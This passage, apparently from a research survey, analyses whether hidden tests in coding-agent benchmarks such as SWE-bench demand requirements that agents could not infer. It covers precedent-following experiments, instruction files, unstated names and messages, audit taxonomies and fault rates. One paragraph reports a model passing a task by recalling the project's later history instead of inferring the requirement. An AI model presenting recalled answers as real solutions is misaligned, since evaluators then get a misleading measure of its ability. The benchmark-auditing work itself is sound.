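He and colleagues ran RepoNorm on 14 versions of six Python projects, and it accepted 1,990 rules. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, checked a sample of 300 against the repositories and judged 258 (86%) correct. Two people independently rechecked 140 rules, drawn from this sample and a second one. They agreed with each other on 126, and on 114 of those they also agreed with the model.

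The 86% figure combines rules taken from written guides with rules inferred from code, and the inferred rules are probably wrong more often. But a rule counted as correct only if every part of it was right, so some of the 42 failures may have described a real convention but, for example, applied it too broadly. Such an error can still make a test unfair. A test based on the first version of the Jinja rule would reject a good filter for multiplying elements.

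If the same error rate holds for the whole collection, about 280 of the 1,990 rules are wrong. Someone who wrote hidden tests for five rules from the collection would have a 47% chance (0.86<sup>5</sup>) that all five rules were right, assuming the errors are independent.

RepoNorm also misses many conventions. Its accepted rules fully covered only 35 of the 160 conventions that He and colleagues separately compiled as relevant to a set of coding tasks. When another model reviewed the uncertain candidates and accepted more rules, the number of fully covered conventions rose to 84, but the share of sampled rules that were correct fell to 75%.

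RepoNorm ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning turned off, so a stronger model might well do better. For now, an auditor can use such a collection as a list of candidate rules to check, each with its evidence attached, but a rule's presence or absence doesn't establish whether a hidden test is fair.

### When precedents disagree

Real codebases often contain two ways of doing the same thing. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, studied how agents handle this in 5,625 trials. For the main experiments, they built a small web service with six files. Three handle requests about tasks (creating, updating and listing them), and three do the same for projects. The agent had to add a request that fetches a single task, and it could follow either of two styles, such as returning the task's identifier as a number or as text. The hidden tests accepted both, so the researchers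 could see which precedent the agent followed.

They repeated this for six pairs of styles and four agents, two using Claude models and two using GPT models. With no examples to follow, the agents chose the same style as one another in 359 of 360 runs. When all six files used the opposite style, the agents switched to it, again in 359 of 360 runs. An agent's defaults from training are therefore a poor predictor of what it will do in a consistent codebase.

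For each pair, the researchers labelled one style the alternative and varied how many files used it.

| Files using the alternative style | Runs that adopted it |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One of the three task files | 21% |
| Two of the three task files | 49% |
| All three task files | 96% |
| All three project files, but no task files | 4% |

In the last row, the files in the service are split evenly between the two styles, and the agents nearly always followed the files closest to the new code. That is usually sensible, since a program that requests a list of tasks will probably request single tasks too. It would be the wrong choice if the maintainers had just converted the project files and meant to convert the task files next. An agent could not distinguish the two situations by reading the current code, but it might by reading the commit history.

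The agents' choices also depended on which files held the examples. In one experiment, two of the three task files returned text identifiers. `gpt-6-sol` used text in none of 15 runs when those were the files for creating and updating tasks, but in all 15 when they were the files for updating and listing. Perhaps the listing file mattered because returning several tasks resembles returning one, but Zhu and colleagues don't establish the reason. An auditor who ran this agent once to see what the repository implied could have reached either answer, even though two of the three files supported text in both versions.

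A hidden test that accepts only one of two styles has little support when the neighbouring code is split two to one between them. An engineer could defend either choice by pointing to an existing file, and a simple count doesn't show which style the maintainers prefer.

Agents sometimes depart from clear precedents. Zhu and colleagues ran similar trials in four open-source web services written in Python, Go and TypeScript. For error handling, the agents followed the nearby code in all 945 working patches that the researchers could classify. When deciding whether to wrap a response in an outer `data` field, they followed it in 355 of 417 working patches. In the Go project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrapper in 30 runs, even though all the nearby code used it. An agent's failure to follow a convention is therefore weak evidence that the repository left it unclear.

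### When the task changes the precedent

Some pull requests are meant to change a convention, so the existing code shows the wrong one to follow. Zhu and colleagues simulated this by making all six files conflict with the style they wanted. Without any instruction, the agents never adopted that style in 60 runs. When a sentence named the style and gave it priority over the existing code, they produced a working patch in that style in 59 of 60 runs.

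A code sample was less reliable than a written rule. With a snippet in the desired style but no rule, 38 of 60 runs succeeded. Sonnet 4.6 ignored a snippet with text identifiers in all 15 of its runs, presumably treating it as one more example to weigh against the other six. In a separate comparison, all 60 runs succeeded with the written rule in the task description, and all 60 succeeded with it in the project's instruction file. In the four open-source projects, adding a rule to the instruction file raised successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120.

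If a task statement didn't mention the new style, a test that accepted only that style would have failed all 60 uninstructed runs. Each of those patches would also have been easy to defend, since it matched every existing file. If a reference patch introduces a new pattern, a builder therefore can't cite the repository's conventions to justify testing for it, because the existing code follows the old one.

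An instruction can specify a change but not how widely to apply it. An instruction to return text identifiers in the new request doesn't require converting the old requests. If the reference patch also converted those and the hidden tests check them, the conversion is a second unstated requirement.

### Written rules and hidden-test scores

Agents readily follow written rules, but *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that instruction files did not significantly improve their scores on hidden tests. The study ran four agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench and on 138 new tasks from 12 less-known projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.21). Files generated by a model lowered it by 0.5% on the SWE-bench tasks and 2% on the new ones, and raised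 the cost of running the agents by more than 20%.

The files affected how the agents worked. The agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when none did. They also ran more tests and read more of the repository when they had a file.

The experiment's design may explain much of the result. For the new tasks, a model wrote detailed task statements and hidden tests, and was told to make the tests pass for any implementation that resolved the task. The researchers then corrected tests that fitted the reference patch too closely. This is good practice, but it removes most of the unstated details that an instruction file could have supplied. The SWE-bench tasks kept their original tests, but none of those projects had instruction files written by developers, so the agents received summaries that a model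 had generated from a repository they could already read.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) comes closer to the relevant case because it uses developers' own context files and the original tests from pull requests. Claude Code passed in 24 of 45 runs without the context file and 25 of 45 with it. Codex passed in 30 of 51 runs without it and 29 of 51 with it. With at most 17 tasks from three projects, the experiment would often have failed to detect even a 30-point difference in pass rate.

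Khatri also examined patches that failed only a few tests and attributed the failures to faulty implementation rather than missing knowledge. In one less clear case, from a library for Google's Firebase service, the tests required the code to refresh a login token in advance, but the agent's code refreshed it after a request failed. Khatri calls this a poor choice of pattern. If the task description didn't ask for the token to be refreshed in advance, that could also be an unstated requirement that neither the code nor the instruction file settled.

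Written rules change how agents write code, but general instruction files may rarely contain the specific detail that a hidden test checks. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including in these files only what the existing documentation lacks, such as a project's unusual conventions.

### Evidence that the environment removes

The evidence an agent has also depends on how the builders prepare the task. Khatri deleted only the commits made after the starting point, while Gloaguen and colleagues removed the entire commit history from their new tasks. Both steps hide the reference patch, but removing the whole history also removes legitimate evidence, such as which of two styles found side by side is newer.

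Studies also differ in the network access they give agents. Khatri blocked GitHub, where a human contributor could have read old review discussions. Gloaguen and colleagues allowed web access, found that agents used it in less than 1% of their tool calls, and saw no sign that any agent had looked up the original pull request. Access could matter more in a project such as Moto, where a human contributor can consult Amazon's documentation or try the real service. An agent without a connection has to rely on what it learned in training.

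A human contributor can also ask a maintainer. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kumar and colleagues observed 19 developers using the coding agent Cursor and found that the main barrier to using it well was that it lacked the developers' tacit knowledge of the repository. In ordinary use, an agent can submit a plan for feedback or receive extra guidance partway through. In the graded tasks described here, the agent has nobody to ask, so it may be unable to discover a convention that a newcomer would have learned with one question, however consistently the project follows it.

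## Requirements only the test's author could know

Hidden tests sometimes check details that the contributor chose while writing the reference patch, such as the name of a new function or the wording of a new error. Before then, an agent could not have learned them even by reading the whole repository and asking every maintainer. People who audit coding tasks keep finding the same few kinds of requirement like this.

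### The name of a new function

Pylint, which checks Python code for mistakes, includes a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in code that give a value's type. For a class whose constructor takes `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

The hidden tests for the task pylint-4551 import `get_annotation`, `get_visibility` and `infer_node` from the module `pylint.pyreverse.utils`. The reference patch introduced `get_annotation`, and the user's report never mentions it. If a patch doesn't add a function with that name to that module, Python raises an `ImportError` while loading the test file and runs none of the tests in it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) uses the task as an example and reports that many valid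 solutions fail this way.

An engineer could have guessed that the new function's name would start with `get_`, because the module already contained `get_visibility`. The rest of the name was open. The user wrote "type hints", which is also the title of the official Python document they linked to, and Python's standard library has a function called `get_type_hints`, so `get_type_hint` is at least as natural a choice as `get_annotation`.

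The engineer also has other choices to make before the name matters. They could extend an existing pyreverse function, add a method to a class, or put the new function in a different module. Suppose that 60% of engineers write a separate function, 70% of those put it in `utils`, 95% of those start its name with `get_`, and 40% of those end it with `annotation`. The test's import would then succeed for only 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.4 ≈ 16% of correct patches. These shares are invented, but they show how little the prefix helps. If everyone who put the function in `utils` used `get_`, the result would rise only to about 17%, and the function would still need to take the arguments and return the kind of value that the test expects.

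Models sometimes pass such tests because they remember the answer. In django-14725, a task from the web framework Django, the tests require a new `edit_only` parameter that the task statement doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added a parameter of that name "around 4.1 or 4.2". OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. A pass from a model that may have seen the project's later history is therefore poor evidence that anyone could have inferred the requirement.

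### Exact wording

*PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) gives an example from the astronomy library Astropy. A user asked for an exception that "tells the user which required columns are actually missing" from a table of measurements over time. The hidden test for the task, astropy-13033, accepts only one message, which begins with "TimeSeries object is invalid" and then lists the expected columns, `['time', 'a']`, and the columns found, `['time', 'b']`.

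A patch that reported "required column 'a' is missing" would fail, even though that message answers the request more directly than the reference patch's message, which makes the reader compare two lists. Even if an older error in the same class supplied the opening words, neither the request nor good practice determines whether the message should name the missing column or list all the columns. The scikit-learn deprecation warning is the same kind of requirement.

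The same problem arises with values, the order of results, and the arguments a function takes. When Dan and colleagues repaired task statements that omitted something the tests enforced, most of their 119 repairs were short additions giving an exact value, string, ordering or function signature.

### A choice between equally good designs

Erlang, a programming language, can store text as a list of character codes (a charlist) or as a block of bytes (a binary). Elixir, a related language, uses binaries for its ordinary strings. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) is a benchmark of 202 tasks in less common languages. In one task, amoc-193, the patch must allow a required description to be a binary as well as a charlist, which was already allowed. Three attempted patches did this, but all failed because the original test required a charlist.

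An engineer could store the binary unchanged or convert it to a charlist on arrival. Either design lets Elixir programmers write ordinary strings, which was the purpose of the change. If other parts of the project could handle only charlists, conversion would be necessary and the test would be fair. The benchmark's builders evidently saw no such need, because they treated the charlist as an unstated constraint and removed it from the test.

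### Behaviour from another issue

SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` finds whole numbers *x* for which *x<sup>n</sup>* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user reported that it missed the solution *x* = 0 whenever *a* was divisible by *p*. In their example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, both 17² and 0<sup>5</sup> leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17, but the function didn't return 0. A patch can fix this with a short check for whether *a* is divisible by *p*.

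The pull request behind this task, sympy-18199, fixed that issue and two others about the same function. According to its summary, `nthroot_mod` now supports composite moduli (non-prime values of *p*). Supporting them takes considerably more work than fixing the missing zero. To solve *x*² ≡ 1 (mod 15), for example, a program can solve the equation modulo 3 and modulo 5 and combine the answers, which gives 1, 4, 11 and 14. The hidden tests cover all three issues, but the task statement describes only the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two issues.

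An engineer who read the function might well notice that it didn't support composite moduli. But noticing the limitation gives them no reason to think this fix has to remove it, especially when the user's example has a prime modulus. The requests for the extra work were in GitHub reports, outside the repository.

Wang and colleagues examined all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found 12 in which the pull request resolved several issues but the task statement described only one. In another 18, people changed or completed the request in issue comments that the agent doesn't see. In sympy-20916, for instance, the reporter posted code with key details only after a maintainer asked for it.

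An automatic link can even attach tests to the wrong issue. In dvc-4872, a task from the data-versioning tool DVC, the pull request fixes one issue, but the task statement comes from a different issue that was linked by accident. An agent that solved the stated problem would have no reason to implement the behavior the tests check.

### Private code and mocks

A hidden test for another DVC task, dvc-3490, relies on a private method and a private flag that the issue never names. In Python, a leading underscore marks a name as private, meaning that outside code shouldn't depend on it. Two patches could behave identically for every user, yet one would fail the test because it stores the same information under a different name. The convention counts against this requirement because contributors are free to change whatever is marked private.

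Tests that use mocks can also constrain how a patch works. A mock stands in for a real component and records the calls it receives. Suppose a test for the weather library replaces the network connection with a mock and checks that the new wind function requests data for station 12 exactly once. A patch that fetches the readings for all stations together would return the right wind speed but fail the test.

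Builders often can't repair these tasks by adding a sentence to the statement, because the sentence would have to describe the reference patch. Dan and colleagues discarded such tasks for that reason. Zhang and colleagues removed 471 tasks from SWE-Gym that they considered impossible to repair by changing the statement. Two models made this judgment for 310 of them. In nearly all the others, a test depended on a private name or an internal module, or checked a mock's calls.

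The task dvc-4005 was a borderline case. Its issue concerns metrics and plots, but the hidden test calls `DvcTree.open` directly. Zhang and colleagues repaired the statement by naming that entry point, and their small model then passed seven of eight attempts, up from none. The addition also revealed where the fix belonged, so some of the improvement may have come from that hint.

### A fair regression test can be a wrong reward label

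Tests like these become much easier to defend once a project has merged the reference patch, as with the scikit-learn warning. Let *R*′ be the repository after the merge. In Astropy's case, *R*′ contains the new error message in both the code and the test. By then, other people's programs may search for that message, so changing it could do real harm.

An engineer working from *R*′ can therefore find the exact wording, but one working from *R*, the repository before the fix, cannot, because the available evidence differs even though the assertion is the same. Similarly, renaming `get_annotation` breaks other code once that code imports it, but before the merge nothing depended on the name.

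This is why Zhang and colleagues can call such a test fair for regressions but wrong as a reward label. Developers use a regression test to detect changes to behavior they have already settled, whereas a reward label is supposed to separate correct patches from incorrect ones. If two patches both fix the Astropy problem and only one happens to use the official sentence, their scores differ only because of information that neither patch's author had.

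A test of wording can therefore be unfair in one task and fair in another from the same repository. In a later Astropy task that starts from *R*′, the test for the error message could be a pass-to-pass test, and a patch that damaged the message should fail. An auditor has to compare each assertion with the repository as it stood when that task began.

### How auditors classify these requirements

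In February 2026, OpenAI sorted most of the faults it found into two groups. Narrow tests enforce particular implementation details, and wide tests check functionality that the statement doesn't mention. By July, OpenAI had renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts". The new term for wide tests places the fault in the statement instead of the test. The old and new terms both describe a mismatch between the statement and the test, which a builder can fix by changing either one.

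Wang and colleagues use five categories, three of which cover unstated requirements. Scope creep covers pull requests that do more than the issue asks, incomplete specification covers requests that people completed or changed in later discussion, and an unspecified literal is an exact value or message missing from the issue. The other two categories cover faulty reference patches and patches that continue earlier work.

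*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer list. It builds a benchmark of whether agents anticipate bugs that a project discovers only later, and uses a language model to screen the hidden tests for 11 kinds of fault, coded B1 to B11. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) had already attached codes from this scheme to a collection of 32,079 training tasks.

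The categories correspond roughly as follows.

| Requirement | OpenAI | Zhang and colleagues | Dan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a new function | Narrow or overly strict test | Unspecified interface | Unstated test requirement | No clear category | B2, implicit naming |
| Exact wording | Narrow or overly strict test | Exact string | Unstated test requirement | Unspecified literal | B2, implicit naming |
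| Design choice | Narrow or overly strict test | Arbitrary design choice | Unstated test requirement | No clear category | B2, or B6, implicit knowledge |
| Behaviour from another issue | Wide test or underspecified prompt | Behaviour beyond the issue | Unstated test requirement | Scope creep | B5, patch artifacts, or B11, multi-issue pull request |
| Private code or mocks | Narrow or overly strict test | Unspecified interface | Unstated test requirement | No clear category | B6, implicit knowledge |

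All five groups consider a test faulty if it demands extra behaviour that the solver could not have known about. All except Dan and colleagues also distinguish extra behaviour from excessive strictness about form. This matters in practice because a builder can often add missing behaviour to the task statement without giving away the solution, but usually can't specify the internal structure of the reference patch without doing so.

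They disagree more about the details of form. Pylint-4551 doesn't clearly fit any of Wang and colleagues' categories, although it is one of the 500 tasks they examined. The only unspecified literal they found among those tasks was Astropy's error message. They generally label a task as incompletely specified only if there is a recorded event, such as a maintainer asking the reporter for more information. That makes the label less dependent on the auditor's opinion, but it may miss reports that are unclear to a newcomer if a maintainer who knows the code understands them and doesn't need to ask.

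The list used by Patel and colleagues applies two standards for what a solver can infer. Code B2 covers names and messages that a solver can't derive "from the problem", while B6 covers internal details that are neither stated nor inferable from the repository. A name that can be inferred from the repository could therefore count as a fault under B2, though an equally inferable internal detail would not count under B6. The model also reports only the first code that applies, so a task with both a naming fault and tests for several issues appears under B2 alone.

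Some codes cover failures that may be deserved. B1 marks tests that span unrelated parts of the code, and Badertdinov and colleagues point out that a patch that fails one of these tests may have broken something. They also compared tasks that had a B code with apparently clean tasks of similar language and size. Given three attempts at each task, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 8% of the tasks with a B code and 28% of the clean ones. Tasks with a B code are evidently harder, but some of the codes concern missing web pages or vague requests, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of unstated test requirements alone.

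### How common the fault is

Auditors have reported very different rates, partly because they counted different things.

| Collection | Tasks examined | What the auditors counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 1,699, chosen at random | Underspecified statement | 38.3% | OpenAI, 2024 |
| SWE-bench | The same 1,699 | Tests that may reject valid solutions | 61.1% | OpenAI, 2024 |
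| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that a model often failed | Serious fault in the tests or statement | 59.4% | OpenAI, February 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | All 500 | Any mismatch between issue and pull request | 13.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | Broken for any reason | About 30% | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | Unstated test requirement as the main defect | 141 tasks (19.3%) | Dan and colleagues |
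| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | Any mismatch between issue and pull request | 44.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| SWE-Gym | 2,001 whose assertions two models judged | A test that rejects a reasonable fix | 55% | Zhang and colleagues |

The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified consists of 35.5 percentage points for narrow tests, 18.8 for wide tests and 5.1 for other faults. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's automated pipeline identified 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken, and human reviewers identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's figure of about 30% lies between the two. Both counts include tasks whose tests are too weak as well as tasks whose tests reject correct patches.

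The measured rate of faulty tasks depends heavily on which tasks are audited. OpenAI picked its 138 tasks because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs, and faulty tasks are more likely to meet that criterion. Wang and colleagues found a mismatch in 41.2% of the 34 tasks that none of 131 agents on a public leaderboard had solved, but in only 5.7% of tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. OpenAI's 59.4% therefore applies only to the tasks it audited. It represents 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

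In SWE-Gym too, the share of tasks with tests that reject correct fixes depends on the mix of difficulty. Zhang and colleagues audited a set of 512 training tasks they had assembled from that collection. Of the 77 tasks their small model had failed in all eight attempts, 83% had such a test, compared with 28% of the tasks it had sometimes solved. The rate for the whole set was about 36%, well below the 55% for all the tasks they judged. They had limited the never-solved tasks to 15% of the set and had already excluded tasks whose statements a model rated as underspecified.

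Two studies of the same benchmark can get different results if they define unstated requirements differently. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found narrow or wide tests in 75, or 15% of the full set. Wang and colleagues examined all 500, but their three categories for unstated requirements cover at most 41 tasks, or 8.2%. Part of the gap may exist because they have no category for function names.

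The share of tasks flagged also depends on how annotators' judgments are combined. In 2024, three annotators rated each SWE-bench task, and OpenAI kept the most severe rating. If each annotator independently had the same chance *q* of flagging the tests of any task, the share with at least one flag would be 1 − (1 − *q*)³, and the published share of 61.1% would imply *q* ≈ 27%. Annotators tend to notice the same faults, so the average annotator probably flagged more than 27% of tasks, but still fewer than 61.1%. OpenAI said the filtering was likely to be overzealous.

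Finally, the collections give agents different amounts of information. SWE-Bench Pro's task statements include requirements and interface descriptions written by people, which should leave fewer gaps than the raw issues in SWE-Gym. But Dan and colleagues count a requirement as unstated even if the repository settles it, while Zhang and colleagues do not. Because their figures of 19.3% and 55% rest on different tasks and different definitions, comparing them doesn't show how much the added information helped.

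For ordinary, unscreened Python tasks, the closest estimates are the 61.1% for SWE-bench and the 55% for SWE-Gym. The SWE-Gym figure may also be somewhat high, because when two of the researchers checked 45 assertions their models had flagged, both agreed in only 33 that the evidence left the requirement open. Reducing 55% in the same proportion would give about 40%, but the sample is too small and too different from the full collection for that to be more than a rough guide. About half of the faulty tasks in that audit involved behaviour the issue didn't ask for, while unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth.

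## Disputed cases

A hidden test often checks several requirements at once, and an engineer may be able to infer only some of them. Such a test is hard to call fair or unfair as a whole, so it helps to separate the requirements first.

### One warning, five requirements

The task scikit-learn-14520, about the ignored `copy` argument, is a good example. Its hidden test, which OpenAI reprints, calls `TfidfVectorizer.transform` with `copy=True` and checks the resulting warning. A patch has to do five things to pass.

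| What the patch must do | Evidence for it | Could an engineer infer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep accepting `copy` | Existing programs may pass it | Yes |
| Warn anyone who passes it | The argument has no effect | No, because other fixes are reasonable |
| Use the category `DeprecationWarning` | The project's rules or its other warnings | Perhaps, after deciding to deprecate |
| Name versions 0.22 and 0.24 | The version in development and any fixed notice period | Only if the project has a fixed notice period |
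| Use the contributors' exact wording | None | No |

The second row is the difficult one because there is a good case for deprecating `copy`. Copying normally protects the caller's data from being overwritten, but `transform` builds a new matrix from raw text, so there is nothing to protect. An engineer who worked this out would see little point in making the parameter work and might well want to warn people about it.

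But a note in the documentation would also tell them, and making the argument work would do no harm beyond using some extra memory. An engineer could defend any of these responses, so the requirement to warn is not determinate.

A written deprecation policy would not change that. Such policies usually cover how to withdraw a feature, including the kind of warning and the length of notice, but not which features to withdraw. If scikit-learn's guide at the time prescribed `DeprecationWarning` and two releases' notice, it would settle the third and fourth rows, but only for engineers who had already chosen to deprecate the argument. It would not justify rejecting a patch that made `copy` work.

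General knowledge of Python doesn't settle the warning category either, because projects use different ones for deprecations. In pandas-53409, a SWE-Gym task that Zhang and colleagues describe, the hidden test requires a `FutureWarning` instead. That task is otherwise easier to judge, because the issue is an explicit request to deprecate passing literal JSON text to `read_json`, so a test can fairly require some kind of warning. But the test also checks the warning's text, which the issue doesn't give.

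Zhang and colleagues had detailed records of 48 training attempts at the pandas task. Eight earned the reward and 15 failed only this test. When the researchers removed the test's check on wording and kept the rest, 11 of those 15 passed. The other four still failed the remaining checks, so an auditor who dismissed the whole test as unfair would have excused those four as well.

### When another system has already chosen the words

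The wording in moto-4846 is arguably easier to infer. The task requires that removing a nonexistent permission raise a `ResourceNotFoundException` with the message "No policy is associated with the given resource." If that message comes from Amazon's cloud, AWS, Moto's contributors had good reason to copy it.

Moto seems to copy Amazon's error messages. Debian's *test_lambda_policy.py*, a test file from a much later version of Moto, compares several of them word for word. One is "Function not found:" followed by the function's identifier. A user's log in *Resource Not Found*, a post on HashiCorp's forum, shows the real service using the same words. People use Moto to test programs that will later run on AWS, and some of those programs may search for an error's text. The requirement is therefore plausibly binding, and it is determinate for anyone who can see what AWS returns.

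The main weakness of this test is that an engineer would struggle to find the exact error message it requires. AWS's *RemovePermission*, the public reference page for this operation, lists `ResourceNotFoundException` with the explanation that the resource does not exist, but doesn't include the message. Moto's own code contains too many possible messages to show which one is right. In Debian's *exceptions.py*, also from a later version, errors named `ResourceNotFoundException` have quite different messages, including "Cannot find layer" and "The resource you requested does not exist." The test file also checks for the second message when someone removes a function's only permission and then requests its policy, so an engineer could sensibly reuse it for a missing permission, and their patch would fail.

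Even the developers of LocalStack, another program that imitates AWS, have used different wording. In a log that a user called hkaiser posted, LocalStack returned "No policy found for:" and an identifier after a request to remove a permission. The same post links to a LocalStack bug report that contains the sentence from Moto's test. The two messages may come from different versions or slightly different situations, but they suggest that the sentence isn't common knowledge.

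Knowledge of AWS should count as professional knowledge here, since nobody could maintain Moto without it. But an engineer who knows AWS well knows which errors it raises and how to reproduce them, and probably hasn't memorised the wording of the messages. An engineer with an AWS account could get the exact text in a few minutes by sending the request to the real service, but an agent without network access can only remember it from training or guess.

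The requirement is idiosyncratic for an offline agent but arguably inferable for an engineer who can reach AWS, even though the assertion and the repository are the same. A task builder who wants to leave the message unstated could include a recording of the real service's reply among the files the agent can read.

Once the statement gave the message, the small model rose from zero to seven passes in eight attempts. The average rise was 2.1 passes out of eight across the 154 repaired tasks that Zhang and colleagues measured before and after, and there was no average change on 92 unaltered tasks that they measured twice. The small model had evidently failed mostly because the statement lacked that sentence. This result does not show whether a larger model could have remembered the message.

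### When naming the interface reveals the fix

The hidden test for dvc-4005 calls the method `DvcTree.open` directly, although the user's report was about the metrics and plots that DVC's commands display.

The argument for the test is that the fault was in `DvcTree.open`, and an engineer who traced the problem back from the commands could have found it. Fixing it there also helps any other part of DVC that uses the method, whereas separate fixes for metrics and plots would leave the original fault in place. Most reviewers would prefer the single fix. The method also isn't marked private.

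But the user asked for correct metrics and plots, and a patch can deliver them by changing the code that calls `DvcTree.open`. Both patches would give that user the same output. A reviewer might ask for the second one to be reorganised, but would find it hard to say that it had failed to resolve the issue. The requirement to fix the method itself is binding only if the repository independently shows how `DvcTree.open` should behave, for example in its documentation or in other code that depends on it. A test that ran the commands and checked their output would be fair to both patches.

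Zhang and colleagues repaired the task by naming `DvcTree.open` in the statement. Two models checked the repair for leaks and accepted it, even though the name also shows where the fix belongs. The small model's improvement is therefore harder to interpret than in the Moto task, where the added message contained no hint about how to fix the bug.

The researchers could find out how much the hint helped by running the eight failed patches from the original task against a test of the metrics and plots commands. If most passed, the model had already been fixing the reported problem and was losing the reward because of where it made the change. If most failed, the hint about location probably accounts for much of the improvement.

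Dan and colleagues dealt with a clearer leak in a task from Tutanota, an encrypted email service. The instruction told the agent to update the error handling around a particular function call, and they replaced this with a description of which error the application should report when decryption fails. The dvc-4005 repair can't be rewritten that way without also changing the test, because a description of correct metrics and plots would leave the agent free to fix them elsewhere in the code.

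### How much did the user ask for?

MONAI is a library for analysing medical images. Its `ToTensor()` converts data into a tensor, the array type used by the machine-learning library PyTorch. In MONAI-2454, a user reported that `ToTensor()` added a dimension to "a numpy array with 0 dims", which holds a single number, in effect turning the number into a one-item list. The user traced this to NumPy's `ascontiguousarray`, which always returns at least one dimension, and demonstrated it with `np.ascontiguousarray(2)`.

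The hidden test checks zero-dimensional arrays, but it also calls `ToTensor()` on the plain Python integer 5. A patch that adds a special case for zero-dimensional arrays handles those but fails on the integer.

In Zhang and colleagues' audit, a group of Anthropic models and a group of OpenAI models reviewed and debated each other's alternative patches but still disagreed about whether a correct patch had to handle the integer. One group argued that it didn't, because the report concerned arrays. The other pointed out that the user had named the root cause and shown it on an integer, so a patch that still mishandles integers leaves the problem unresolved. This was one of 128 tasks in the audit for which only one group upheld the verdict that the tests reject a correct patch.

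Neither side relied on a convention. They agreed on how the code worked but disagreed about what the user's words asked for, so a survey of MONAI's naming patterns or error messages would not have helped. The repository could have helped in a narrower way if it showed that `ToTensor()` was supposed to accept plain numbers.

An engineer often has to fix more than the literal example in a report. The SymPy user gave one string that crashed `kernS`, and a patch that handled only that string would be wrong. But the MONAI user named the whole class of affected inputs, zero-dimensional arrays, and the narrow patch fixes all of them. The user's demonstration passed an integer to `ascontiguousarray`, not to `ToTensor()`.

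The narrow patch is the worse of the two fixes, but it seems to be correct, so the assertion about the integer is unfair. This is a close call, and the assertion would be fair if the user had written `ToTensor(2)` in their demonstration.

### An application called Sample

The vuls scanner lists the applications installed on a Mac. In the task that Dan and colleagues repaired, the hidden test supplies an application at `/System/Applications/Sample.app` whose name fields the scanner cannot read. To pass, the scanner must report the name `Sample` and an empty version, but the original instruction was to use the directory's name, `Sample.app`.

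A Mac user might expect `Sample` anyway. macOS usually hides the `.app` ending, and the scanner's list would normally omit it for an application whose name fields are readable. A list with both "Calendar" and "Sample.app" would look inconsistent.

However, the instruction, as Dan and colleagues quote it, required agents to preserve names "exactly as returned, trimming only whitespace". An agent that had just read the word "exactly" had a sound reason not to remove four characters from the only name available, so the test should not reject its patch. This holds even if the rule covers only names the system returns and the system returned none here.

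Some agents instead kept the error text that appeared in place of the unreadable name, which is much harder to defend. An error message in the name column of a list of installed software is misleading, and vuls is written in Go, where a text field is empty unless the program fills it in. An agent could cite "exactly as returned" here too, but few engineers would expect a maintainer to accept the result, so the test can fairly reject those patches.

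The repaired instruction tells agents to remove the extension and to leave unreadable fields empty. No configuration had solved the task before the repair, but all five systems that Dan and colleagues tested solved it afterward. Because the repair added both requirements at once, the improvement doesn't show how many of the earlier failures were due to the extension alone.

### Judging assertions instead of tasks

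A single label for each of these tasks would hide differences in how fair its individual requirements are. MONAI-2454 has a fair assertion about arrays and a doubtful one about an integer. The vuls test fairly rejects error text but unfairly rejects `Sample.app`. In the scikit-learn task, even a single assertion is too broad for one label, because it checks the warning's existence, category and wording together.

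Labels for whole tasks also make long test suites look worse. If each assertion independently has a 5% chance of being unfair, a task with 20 assertions has a 64% chance of containing at least one unfair assertion (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>), compared with 5% for a task with one. A similar pattern appears in Zhang and colleagues' data. Among the original training tasks that their small model sometimes solved, the audit found a test that rejects correct patches in 12.3% of tasks with one fail-to-pass test and 31.8% of tasks with four or more. Tasks with more tests may differ in other ways, but a builder who removes every task with a fault will tend to discard the most thoroughly tested ones.

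Much of a flawed task's grading may still be sound. Zhang and colleagues took 20 flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved, disabled every assertion they had flagged as unfair, and graded the failed patches again. Of the 515 patches, 153 (about 30%) now passed, so the unfair assertions accounted for those failures. The other 362 still failed assertions that nobody had flagged, and many of those patches were presumably wrong.

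They chose those 20 tasks partly because a program could disable the flagged assertions cleanly. Across all 142 flawed tasks in that training set, the program could not cleanly disable 104 of the 221 flagged assertions. In dvc-4005, for example, the test reaches everything it checks through `DvcTree.open`, so removing that call would leave nothing to grade. An auditor can still judge such assertions separately, but a builder can't always remove an unfair assertion and keep the rest of the test.

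### Between two conventions

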